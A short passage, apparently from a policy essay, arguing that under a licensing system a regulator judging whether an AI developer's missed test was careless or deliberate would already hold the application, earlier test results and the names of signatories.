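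A regulator with a licensing system would still have to judge whether a developer was careless, reckless or malicious, but only if the developer broke its license conditions. If a company missed a required test, the regulator would need to find out whether its staff had misunderstood the rule or skipped the test to meet a deadline. The regulator would already have the application, the earlier test results and the names of the people who signed them, which is far more than outsiders usually have when judging a company's intentions.
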